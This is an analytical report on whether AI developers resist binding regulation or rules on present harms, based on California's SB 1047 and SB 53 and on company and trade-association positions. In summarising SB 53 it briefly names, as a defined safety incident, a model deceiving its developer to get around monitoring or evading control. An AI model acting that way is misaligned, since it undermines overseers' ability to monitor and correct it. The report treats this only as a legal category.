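# Do AI developers divide over voluntary versus binding rules, or over the type of harm?

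## What is being claimed, and how could it be tested?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Since 2023 most have published safety frameworks, which set out how a company will test its models for catastrophic risk and what safeguards it will apply if it finds something dangerous. Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass casualties or very large damage, for example from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that its developer can no longer control. No law required the first of these frameworks. Over the same period, developers and their trade associations have contested many proposed laws on present harms, meaning those that AI products already cause to identifiable people, such as injury to children who use chatbots.

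Critics of the industry describe the second half of this pattern. In *Senator Padilla Condemns OpenAI Effort to Stifle Chatbot Protections*, Steve Padilla, the California state senator behind a 2025 law on chatbots, accused OpenAI of planning a ballot initiative to keep that law as it is and prevent stronger rules. Branch (2025), testifying to a House committee for the consumer group Public Citizen, described pressure on Congress to grant developers broad immunity and to preempt state AI laws, overriding them with federal law. Both oppose the companies in these disputes, so their account of the companies' motives needs checking against the companies' own filings and statements.

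One common explanation of the pattern, the harm-type explanation, is that developers accept rules on catastrophic risk and resist rules on present harms. A rule about a disaster that has not happened may cost companies little today, while a rule about chatbots and children affects a product already on sale. Legislators draw the same distinction. In an August 2024 letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats, Representative Zoe Lofgren objected that California's SB 1047, a bill on the largest AI models, addressed "hypothetical existential risks" while mostly ignoring misinformation, discrimination and other harms with evidence behind them. Lofgren was criticising the bill, not explaining the companies' conduct. But most large developers also opposed the bill she thought too concerned with distant harms, which is some evidence against the harm-type explanation.

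The rival, voluntary-versus-binding explanation is that developers accept voluntary commitments and resist legal duties, whatever the type of harm. When OpenAI opposed SB 1047, State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied in *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024) that it "asks large AI labs to do what they've already committed to doing". A day later, two former OpenAI employees, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), made his implied point explicit in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*. They wrote that developers had already "largely agreed" to the bill's requirements, and that the main difference was that the bill would make companies show the public that they were keeping their commitments and hold them accountable if they were not.

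David Evan Harris, who worked on civic integrity and responsible AI at Facebook and Meta from 2018 to 2023, made a more general case to a US Senate subcommittee on 17 September 2024. "Voluntary self-regulation is a myth," Harris said, according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024) of the hearing, and AI laws need "shalls rather than mays". Harris had watched lobbyists for companies and industry groups in California ask legislators at the last minute to replace "shall" with "may". That edit makes a bill's requirements optional without changing its subject, as one would expect if the companies objected to being legally bound. However, the two California bills Harris had helped write concerned deepfakes and elections, which are present harms, so a company that objected only to rules on present harms would have had reason to ask for the same edit. Harris also told the senators that lobbyists try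 to "kill or hobble" AI legislation in general while chief executives call for regulation. This is more direct evidence for the voluntary-versus-binding explanation, but it is an insider's impression and not a count of bills.

### What the companies had promised

The promises behind these remarks date from 2023 and 2024. On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to the eight undertakings in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), which included security testing before release, partly by independent experts, and protection for unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. According to Mondaq's *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards*, the announcement described the undertakings as lasting until regulations on substantially the same issues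 came into force. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including xAI and China's Zhipu, signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Some companies already had a framework. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Anna Makanju, then OpenAI's vice-president of global affairs, pointed to the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI had adopted in 2023. In the same announcement the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments and added that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them.

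Wiener's comparison between the bill and these promises holds up well for the core of SB 1047, which was testing large models for catastrophic risk and putting safeguards in place, but less well for the rest. Fortune (2024) reported that the bill also called for a "full shutdown" capability and would have required developers to keep a copy of their safety plan for five years after a model ceased to be available. The bill also included whistleblower protections. None of these provisions is in the White House or Seoul texts. A company could therefore keep all its promises and still object to something new in the bill, so opposition to SB 1047 does not by itself show that a company objected to being legally bound.

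### Degrees of legal obligation

The word "binding" also has several meanings. The list below orders them from the weakest constraint on a developer to the strongest, based on how early and how directly a public authority can intervene.

- A voluntary promise is one that the company makes and can revise. The Seoul signatories may change their approach as the science develops, provided that they explain the change publicly.
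- A disclosure duty obliges a developer to publish plans, test results or incidents. The law may list the topics that a plan has to cover, but it leaves the developer to decide how strict the safeguards will be. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, is the leading example. The largest companies must disclose their safety protocols and report the most critical safety incidents, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*.
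- An independent audit requirement gives an outside party the job of checking what the developer reports. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, proposed in 2024 that Congress require audits for some AI systems and set up a federal authority to license the auditors, as *Former OpenAI, Meta, Google officials urge Congress to adopt AI safety* (2024) recounted.
- Post-harm liability is legal responsibility for damage after it has happened. A court decides who pays, and the developer owes nothing if no damage occurs.
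- Pre-harm enforcement is the power to penalise or restrain a developer for inadequate safeguards before any harm. SB 1047 went some way towards this: as Saunders and Kokotajlo described the bill, a company could face consequences if it misled the public and so created an imminent threat to public safety.
- Blocking authority is the legal power of an agency or court to stop or reverse the release of a model. A licensing regime of the kind that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed could supply it. Harris compared AI licensing to the licensing of doctors and lawyers, who can no longer practise if they violate their profession's code.

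The order is rough, and it does not rank measures by how much they burden developers. Toner told the Senate subcommittee that it was very unclear how responsibility for unintended outcomes should be divided among the companies that build and use an AI system. A liability statute might burden a developer less than a disclosure duty with large fines if it leaves that question open, but far more if it holds the developer responsible.

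Even a voluntary promise may carry some legal risk. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, can act against companies that deceive consumers, and *Those AI commitments from the tech companies aren't just voluntary* argues that this power covers public promises about AI safety. The agency considers the overall impression a statement leaves on a reasonable consumer, so vague wording is a limited defence. It has brought hundreds of cases over privacy policies on this basis, although most ended in settlements. The article does not present this as a substitute for legislation. Deception law punishes companies for breaking their promises, so it hardly constrains a company that has made few.

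Another difficulty is that how binding a rule is doesn't determine how much it demands. The voluntary Seoul commitment not to deploy a dangerous model requires as much of a company as anything on the list, while SB 53, which is law, mainly requires documents. Legislators also combine the two in different ways. In *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* (2026), the lawmakers behind the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois called for companies to agree to pace the development of more powerful models, with independent verification. Such an agreement would be demanding but would have no statute behind it.

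The voluntary-versus-binding explanation therefore needs to be more exact. In its strict form, developers resist any legal duty, and a single well-documented case of a developer supporting a binding rule counts against it. A graded form, in which resistance grows as the law gives public authorities more power over the developer, seems more plausible. It is also much harder to refute, because its defenders can attribute almost any support to the rule being mild. To be testable, it has to specify the point on the list beyond which developers stop supporting a rule, and that point has to stay the same for later bills. The harm-type explanation is hard to refute for a similar reason, since its defenders can attribute any opposition to a catastrophic-risk bill to poor drafting.

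### What each explanation predicts

Together, the two distinctions give four kinds of measure. The table shows how each explanation predicts developers will respond to all four, using the strict form of the voluntary-versus-binding explanation.

| | Catastrophic risk | Present harm |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary measure | Harm-type: accept. Voluntary-versus-binding: accept. | Harm-type: resist. Voluntary-versus-binding: accept. |
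| Binding rule | Harm-type: accept. Voluntary-versus-binding: resist. | Harm-type: resist. Voluntary-versus-binding: resist. |

Both explanations predict the same behaviour in the top left and bottom right cells, which contain the pattern that prompted the debate. Another safety framework, or another fight over a chatbot bill, therefore cannot favour one explanation over the other. Only developers' responses to binding rules on catastrophic risk and voluntary measures on present harms can do that. A developer that supported a binding rule on present harms would be evidence against both explanations.

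Some voluntary measures do address present harms. In the White House commitments of 2023, for example, seven companies promised to develop watermarks or similar ways of telling users when content is AI-generated, to reduce fraud and deception. This fits the voluntary-versus-binding explanation, but it is weak evidence. The companies signed a single package that also covered biosecurity and cybersecurity, so it is unclear whether they would have agreed to watermarking alone. Voluntary commitments also usually become public because companies have agreed to them, while proposals they reject in private are rarely recorded, so the record will consist mostly of acceptances whichever explanation is right. Signing is also easier than following through. Harris said in 2024 that there had been "very little clear progress" on the White House commitments or on the AI elections accord, another non-binding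 pact. A defender of the harm-type explanation could also reply that a promise does not count as a rule.

The test therefore depends mostly on binding rules about catastrophic risk, where a developer has to respond to a text that legislators wrote and a refusal is likely to leave a public record. But many proposals cover both kinds of harm. Harris described meeting researchers at conferences who feared that AI could wipe out humanity, and finding almost no disagreement with them about policy. They too wanted liability, licensing and registration, which Harris favoured because of discrimination, election interference and harm to children. A developer that opposes a general licensing law could therefore be objecting to its coverage of either kind of harm. Bills confined to catastrophic risk are clearer tests, and SB 1047 and SB 53 both come close.

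### How to read a company's position

General statements about regulation are poor evidence for either explanation. In a letter protesting OpenAI's opposition to a particular bill, Saunders and Kokotajlo quoted Sam Altman, its chief executive, as saying that the company would "aggressively support all regulation". A registered position, which is the stance a company or trade association formally files on a bill, is better evidence. In California, legislative staff list a bill's supporters and opponents in the analyses they prepare for committees. Organisations also file conditional positions, such as "support if amended" and "oppose unless amended".

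The amendments a company requests reveal more about its position than the label it uses. "Support if amended" sounds friendlier than "oppose unless amended", but either can come with a demand to remove a bill's central provision. If a company asks to make a duty optional, or to take away an agency's power to act before harm occurs, it objects to how binding the rules are. If it asks to drop a category of harm and leaves the enforcement provisions alone, that supports the harm-type explanation. Some objections fit neither explanation. For example, Wiener wrote in reply to OpenAI that the company wanted the matter left to Congress, which on its face is an objection to who makes the rule.

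A company may be neutral on a bill because amendments have met its main objections, because its staff disagree, or because it expects others to defeat the bill. It is therefore safest to count neutrality on a binding catastrophic-risk rule as neither support nor opposition. Neutrality is weak evidence against both explanations, since the harm-type explanation predicts support and the strict voluntary-versus-binding explanation predicts opposition.

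Companies also lobby through trade associations, so a developer that has filed nothing may still be paying for opposition. Transformer's *Wiener* reported that the opponents of SB 1047 included the trade association TechNet and the AI Alliance, a group that Meta and IBM back. It is hard to tell how much an association's position reflects that of any one member. BSA, which represents business software companies, includes OpenAI and Microsoft alongside Docusign, Dropbox and Zoom, and most of its members do not train frontier models. An association's opposition is some evidence about a member developer that has stayed silent, but if a developer has filed its own letter, that letter should take precedence.

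## Did developers oppose binding catastrophic-risk rules in California in 2024?

SB 1047 is the clearest test from 2024 because it would have placed legal duties on developers, almost all of them concerning catastrophic risk. Wiener introduced the bill in February, both houses passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The text changed several times before the bill passed, often at companies' request, so it matters which version a company was responding to.

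### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), applied to "covered models", defined until 2027 as those whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power. A company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) took on a developer's duties only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the computing thresholds but not the dollar amounts. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis for a June hearing, the most advanced models of the time used roughly a tenth of the qualifying amount of computation.

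The bill's duties aimed to prevent "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight in ways that would be criminal for a person, and other harms of comparable severity. It did not cover discrimination, misinformation or injury to individual chatbot users. A company that opposed only rules on present harms would therefore have had little reason to object to the bill's scope.

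The main duties on developers followed the life of a model:

- Before training, a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and adopt a written safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe the tests, the safeguards and the conditions for a shutdown in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the company had complied. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and show the Attorney General the full one on request.
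- Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, keep enough information for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.
- From 2026 the developer had to hire an independent auditor every year. It also had to send the Attorney General an annual compliance statement signed by a senior officer, and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

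The shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled. Other provisions protected whistleblowers and required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

California's Attorney General could sue a developer that broke these rules, but could seek civil penalties only if the violation caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The penalties could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the model's training computation for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. For a model at the $100 million threshold, that meant up to $10 million and $30 million. The Attorney General could also seek damages or an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something. The text did not limit injunctions to cases where harm had already occurred.

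SB 1047 therefore combined nearly every degree of legal obligation, from disclosure to enforcement before any harm occurred. It did not create a licensing system or require an agency to approve models in advance. But courts would have had a limited power to block releases, since they could have enforced the ban on unreasonably risky ones by injunction. Such an injunction would have been hard to obtain. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written by Calvin for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explains that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury.

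### What changed in August

Wiener made his largest concessions on 15 August, when the bill passed the Assembly Appropriations Committee. The table compares the version that the privacy committee proposed in June with the final text. Most of the differences date from the August amendments.

| Provision | Committee proposal, June 2024 | Final text, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for developers | "Reasonable assurance" that a model poses no unreasonable risk of critical harm | "Reasonable care" to avoid such a risk |
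| Civil penalties on developers | Available without proof of harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat to public safety |
| Court remedies | Injunction, full shutdown or deletion of the model | Injunction; no mention of shutdown or deletion |
| Supervision | A new Frontier Model Division under a five-member board | An existing state agency, with a nine-member board |
| Audits | From 2028, an auditor's certificate before release | From 2026, a yearly audit but no certificate |
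| Safety protocol | Copy to the new division | Redacted copy to the public, full copy to the Attorney General on request |

Wiener also dropped the penalty of perjury for false compliance statements. That provision was the basis for an often repeated claim that the bill could send software developers to jail for failing to anticipate misuse of their products. Wiener called the claim "categorically false".

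Observers disagreed about how much the amendments mattered. Zeff (2024) reported in *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* that they reduced the state's power over AI labs. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, who still opposed the bill, called them "more about optics than substance", according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). Zeff's account fits the text better on penalties, because the state could no longer fine a developer for weak safeguards alone. But the amended bill kept the release ban, the shutdown duty and the injunction, and mandatory audits would have begun two years earlier.

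### Where each company stood

Lovely (2024) reported in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* that no major AI company supported the bill as of mid-August. The companies' positions otherwise varied a good deal.

IBM opposed the California bill outright, Google registered its position as "oppose unless amended" and Meta registered "concerns", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, which drew on an analysis for the Assembly Judiciary Committee. Google told legislators that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, as quoted in The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*.

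Meta's objections went beyond "concerns". The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* reports that in June Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, sent Wiener a five-page letter objecting to a mandate to meet standards that did not exist and to "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". In August Kevin McKinley, Meta's state policy manager, told the Los Angeles Times editorial board that the company shared Wiener's goals but that this was "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix".

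OpenAI took no public position on SB 1047 until mid-August. On 21 August, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill (OpenAI, 2024). Ghaffary (2024) reported that the company also had registered lobbyists working on the bill by the time the Assembly passed it.

A Microsoft lobbyist told Lovely that the company was officially neutral but preferred a national law. Microsoft wrote to lawmakers about the bill, and its trade association BSA registered as "oppose unless amended", but this report counts Microsoft as neutral because the company's own statement takes precedence.

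Elon Musk, who runs xAI, was the exception. On 26 August he wrote on X that it was a tough call but that California should "probably pass" the bill. This was a personal post, not a registered position, and Musk was suing OpenAI, a competitor that opposed the bill. But his support was consistent with an open letter he signed in 2023, which asked AI labs to pause training their most powerful models for six months and governments to step in if the labs would not.

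Trade associations opposed the bill earlier and more firmly than their members did. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, the Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association among the opponents. It listed no frontier developer on either side. TechNet's members included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic, although Anthropic contradicted TechNet on several points in its letters that summer.

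The harm-type explanation predicts that developers would accept a bill like this, and most did not. Its defenders can blame the drafting, and Google's conditional position gives them some support. The August amendments partly test this defense. If drafting had been the main problem, opposition should have softened after Wiener changed the standard of care, restricted penalties and abandoned the new division. Six days later, OpenAI declared its opposition in writing and did not ask for a change to any of the bill's duties. On 23 August the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert*, on behalf of a coalition of associations, told legislators that no amount of clarification could repair the bill. Drafting may still explain Google's position, but it does not explain OpenAI's or the coalition's.

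### Which objections were objections to being bound?

Kwon based OpenAI's case on federal competence, arguing that biological, chemical and nuclear risks were matters of national security, that federal agencies had the expertise to manage them, and that states would compete with those agencies for scarce staff. A company could make this argument and still be willing to accept the same duties from Congress.

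But the letter contains little evidence of that willingness. OpenAI named three federal bills it supported, but as it described them, none would place a safety duty on developers. One would give congressional backing to the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests models and writes guidance; another would widen access to research computing; and the third would fund AI education. The letter also praised the White House's voluntary commitments. Developers' later demands for federal rules are a better test of whether this objection was sincere.

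OpenAI then listed subjects on which it thought states could legislate, including two present harms, bias in hiring and deepfakes. It was inviting states to regulate present harms while asking them to leave catastrophic risk alone, which is the reverse of what the harm-type explanation predicts. An offer to "engage" with legislators commits the company to very little, so this is weaker evidence than the opposition itself, but it supports the same conclusion.

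Trade associations made a similar objection. In May, the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) joined the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and others in a letter complaining that the bill regulated AI technology "as opposed to its high-risk applications". In August, NetChoice (2024) and other groups wrote in a joint letter that the harms in the bill were "theoretical" and that there were no real-world examples of anyone using such models to cause mass casualties. Taken literally, the objection to regulating model development rules out any binding safety law for frontier developers, however well drafted, which makes it the closest thing in the record to an objection to being bound at all.

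Even so, the associations did not quite reject all legislation. In their 6 September veto request, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and its allies wrote that there was "no fixing this bill" and that many of their members had supported the White House commitments. They added that they would support something similar in California the following year, by executive order or by a bill, perhaps building on new federal safety standards. In May the coalition had also suggested considering safety protocols once the federal standards agency had finished its work. These offers are hardly evidence that the coalition would have accepted a strong law, because both concerned a text that nobody had written yet, and the associations made the September one when only the governor's decision remained.

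The associations objected to liability by comparing a model to an engine and the bill to a law that made the engine's designer guarantee that nobody would ever build a dangerous vehicle around it. In their view, responsibility should rest with the person who intended the harm. That principle would excuse developers from almost any duty to prevent misuse, so this argument too comes close to an objection to binding rules. The analogy also misdescribed the final bill, which required reasonable care, not a guarantee. According to Calvin, the August amendments also made clear that a developer would be responsible for a malicious user's actions only if its model had materially enabled the harm.

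The objection about open models was narrower and stronger. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, so anyone can download and alter them without the company's supervision. The final bill still held the original developer responsible for copies that others had fine-tuned, as long as the fine-tuning stayed below a threshold of nearly a third of the original computation. In June, the privacy committee's staff had doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety after so much further training. They cited leaked and possibly unreliable figures that GPT-4's initial training used 13 trillion tokens, the fragments of text on which a model trains. OpenAI's guidance suggested that about 200,000 tokens of fine-tuning, or around one part in 65 million of that total, could begin to change a model's behaviour.

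People with no stake in Meta's success also faced this difficulty. On 8 August, Mozilla (2024), the AI research group EleutherAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face supported the bill's goals but asked Wiener to change it so it would not harm the open-source community. Their complaint was about how a binding rule would treat one way of releasing models, so it is not evidence for either explanation.

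Arguments about competitiveness and cost are harder to classify, because nearly any binding rule imposes some cost and a company can always warn that it will drive business elsewhere. OpenAI predicted that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California. But as Lovely pointed out, the bill applied to any company doing business in the state, so moving the head office would not have avoided it. Wiener recalled that technology companies had predicted a similar exodus over California's 2018 privacy law and that it had not happened. The best evidence on cost came from Anthropic (2024), which already did much of what the bill required. It had applied its own safety framework to two major product launches and called it a "reasonable burden" for any company rich enough to train a covered model.

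### Anthropic's two letters

Anthropic made that remark in a letter that Hank Dempsey, its state and local policy lead, wrote on 23 July to Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, the chair of the Appropriations Committee. In the letter, labelled "support if amended", Anthropic said it did not support the bill in its current form. It committed to supporting the bill if legislators adopted all of its amendments, but said it "may or may not" do so if they adopted only some.

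Anthropic agreed with what it called the bill's "safety core," which was that companies should have a safety plan, be honest about it, and have an incentive to make it work. It did not think the private sector had adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risk without regulation. It mainly objected to pre-harm enforcement. The July draft required safety plans to meet certain standards and let the state sue for large penalties if they fell short, even if no harm had occurred.

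Dempsey proposed three rules in its place. A company spending more than $100 million to train a model would have to publish a safety plan, but the state would not prescribe its contents. Enforcement before any harm occurred would deal mainly with honesty. If a defective plan materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability even if someone else had misused the model.

The detailed amendments allowed slightly more enforcement than this summary suggests. The state could still have acted against a company that failed to publish or implement a plan, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic was therefore proposing to make voluntary frameworks like the ones companies had promised at Seoul legally binding, while letting each company write its own.

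Anthropic's other requests would have reduced the burden further. It asked legislators to drop the proposed Frontier Model Division, remove the rules for cloud providers, narrow the whistleblower protections and extend the deadline for reporting incidents from 72 hours to 15 days. It also asked them to replace the penalty of deleting a model's weights with a requirement to keep a minimal number of copies under high security.

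In its letter, Anthropic rejected prescriptive standards because nobody yet knew what good practice was. Its own framework, the first in the industry, was less than a year old. The company's leaders, including its chief executive, had spent months drafting it, and the first product launch under it still exposed many ambiguities. Anthropic argued that if a state agency wrote standards at that stage, it might be wrong about what prevented catastrophes, and companies would then have to follow ineffective rules.

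Anthropic took the opposite position from the trade associations on liability. Dempsey wrote that a court would rightly not blame a laptop manufacturer for an attack a terrorist planned on its machine, because the manufacturer could not have prevented it. On this view, AI models are different because developers can train them to refuse destructive requests, so developers have a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps against it.

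After the August amendments, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote to Newsom on 21 August, the date of OpenAI's letter of opposition. Anthropic (2024) now judged that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though Amodei said the company was not certain. He described the new text as halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had proposed. The letter fell a little short of support because it did not ask Newsom to sign the bill.

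Amodei still had concerns about enforcement before any harm had occurred. The Attorney General could seek injunctions under any part of the bill, and a state agency could issue binding rules for auditors, who would then judge whether developers had taken "reasonable care". Legislators had also kept the cloud rules, the 72-hour deadline and the broad whistleblower provisions. Anthropic expected these burdens to be manageable if the state used its powers with restraint.

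Amodei also answered OpenAI's main argument, without naming the company. He wrote that the federal government might in theory be best placed to handle national security risks, but he doubted that Congress would act in time. Anthropic thought serious misuse might be possible within one to three years. He expected that more prescriptive rules could make sense in as little as two to three years, once best practice had settled. Later observers can use that forecast to check whether the objection was really about timing.

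The two letters are difficult to reconcile with the strict voluntary-versus-binding explanation. Anthropic asked for a legal duty to publish and follow a safety plan, and for wider liability after a catastrophe. It then gave qualified approval to a bill that contained more pre-harm enforcement than it had wanted. A less generous reading is that Anthropic already had a safety plan and was asking the state to impose the same burden on competitors that didn't. Such self-interest may explain why Anthropic accepted a binding rule, but under the strict explanation it would not have accepted one at all.

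The graded form of the explanation fits the evidence better. In July, Anthropic accepted disclosure duties and liability after harm, but opposed letting the state judge the content of safety plans before any harm. This suggests that Anthropic's cut-off was somewhere between post-harm liability and pre-harm enforcement, although its August letter shows that it was prepared to tolerate a rule somewhat past that point.

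### The case against waiting for harm

Critics thought Anthropic had asked for too much. Lovely, citing Vox, reported that safety-focused groups had expected the company to welcome more oversight and were disappointed. A researcher at a leading AI company told Lovely that colleagues working on safety were "annoyed" by Anthropic's July letter. Wiener liked most of Anthropic's proposals but was reluctant to entirely give up enforcement before harm occurs.

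The privacy committee's staff had already set out the main counter-argument in June. They quoted the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, which argued that governments would almost certainly act too late if they waited for concrete harm before regulating frontier models. The threat of liability is also weaker when the possible harm far exceeds a company's assets, because the company can pay no more than it owns. Damages also cannot undo mass casualties. Staff noted that the risk assessments in the bill broadly matched what developers already claimed to do, which makes it harder to argue that the state would be imposing untested methods.

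Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who had defended the bill, told The Markup that companies should not be trusted to follow their own procedures when money and reputation were at stake. He said he had witnessed a safety violation in 2022, when Microsoft gave a few thousand users in India early access to an OpenAI model without approval. Wiener said at legislative hearings that nobody knew who would run these companies in five years, or what pressure they would be under to make a profit.

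Kokotajlo's example weakens Anthropic's proposal less than it first appears to, because a company that broke its own published plan would have faced enforcement under the July amendments too. But the amendments offered no good remedy against a company that wrote a weak plan and followed it. Amodei conceded part of this in August, when he wrote that transparency alone could allow companies to declare very weak practices and face only public disapproval. Anthropic relied on liability to correct that, while its critics wanted the state to be able to intervene earlier. Both sides accepted that the law should bind developers, but they disagreed over when and how.

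### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill mainly because it sorted models by size and cost. In his veto message he wrote that this could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and so applied strict standards even to basic functions of large models.

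These reasons overlap with the trade associations' case. Three weeks earlier, the California Chamber of Commerce had told Newsom that equating a model's size with its risk made the bill both too broad and too narrow. But Newsom did not endorse the objections that would have ruled out a binding state law. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, which is at odds with any law that would apply only after harm had occurred. He also wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did nothing, which conflicts with OpenAI's view that frontier models were a federal matter.

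It is unclear how far the companies' lobbying influenced Newsom's veto. Afterward, he convened a group of experts to propose a framework for regulating frontier models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Wiener returned with a new bill in 2025.

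## Does Anthropic's support for California's SB 53 refute the claim?

Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's second bill on frontier models, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Both bills dealt almost entirely with catastrophic risk, but SB 53 placed much lighter duties on developers. Anthropic gave SB 1047 qualified approval at most, yet it endorsed SB 53 three weeks before the bill became law. A company that objected only to rules on present harms would have had no reason to treat the bills differently, and one that objected to every legal duty would have opposed both, so neither position explains Anthropic's response.

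### What SB 53 requires

Wiener describes SB 1047 as a liability law and SB 53 as a transparency law, according to the United States Studies Centre. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as enacted, mostly supports his description. It applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who trains or starts to train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Most of the duties and all of the civil penalties apply to "large frontier developers", those that together with their affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

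SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades the control of its developer or user. Harm to an individual chatbot user falls outside the definition, as it did in SB 1047.

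A large frontier developer has four main duties:

- It must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of using models inside the company. If the company makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.
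- By the time it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the part that outside evaluators played. Smaller frontier developers publish only basic facts, such as the model's intended uses.
- It must send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The default is every three months, but the company can set another reasonable schedule.
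- It must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Smaller frontier developers have this duty too.

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The term also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring.

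The whistleblower provisions protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents. A company may not retaliate against them for reporting a substantial catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to the company's retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

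Only the Attorney General can seek civil penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. A large developer can be penalized if it fails to publish a required document or report an incident, makes a materially false statement about its safety practices, or fails to comply with its own framework.

Earlier versions of SB 53 were stronger. In its analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the changes legislators had made "to address opposition concerns". They had removed independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They had also removed the Attorney General's power to redefine which developers the bill covered, and instead required a yearly report of recommendations to the legislature.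 Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The San Francisco Public Press reported that bargaining in the final weeks also narrowed the whistleblower protections, which exclude freelancers, outside partners and most junior staff.

| Degree of obligation | SB 1047, final text (vetoed) | SB 53 (enacted) |
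|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duty | Redacted safety protocol; incident reports within 72 hours | Safety framework and a report on each new model; incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Post-harm liability | Damages, and penalties tied to the cost of training | No new liability for damage |
| Pre-harm enforcement | Penalties for an imminent threat to public safety; injunctions to enforce reasonable care | Penalties for breaking the reporting rules or the company's own framework |
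| Blocking authority | Ban on unreasonably risky releases, enforceable by injunction | None |

SB 53 is slightly more than a disclosure law, because the state can fine a company for departing from its framework before anything has gone wrong. But the company writes the framework, so the Attorney General can hold it only to the company's own view of what is safe.

### Why Anthropic endorsed it

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after legislators last made major amendments to it. The company was the only frontier developer on the committee's list of supporters, and no frontier developers were listed as opponents. Anthropic would have preferred a federal law, but wrote that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington". It had doubts about SB 1047, but supported SB 53 mainly because the new bill relied on disclosure rather than "prescriptive technical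 mandates".

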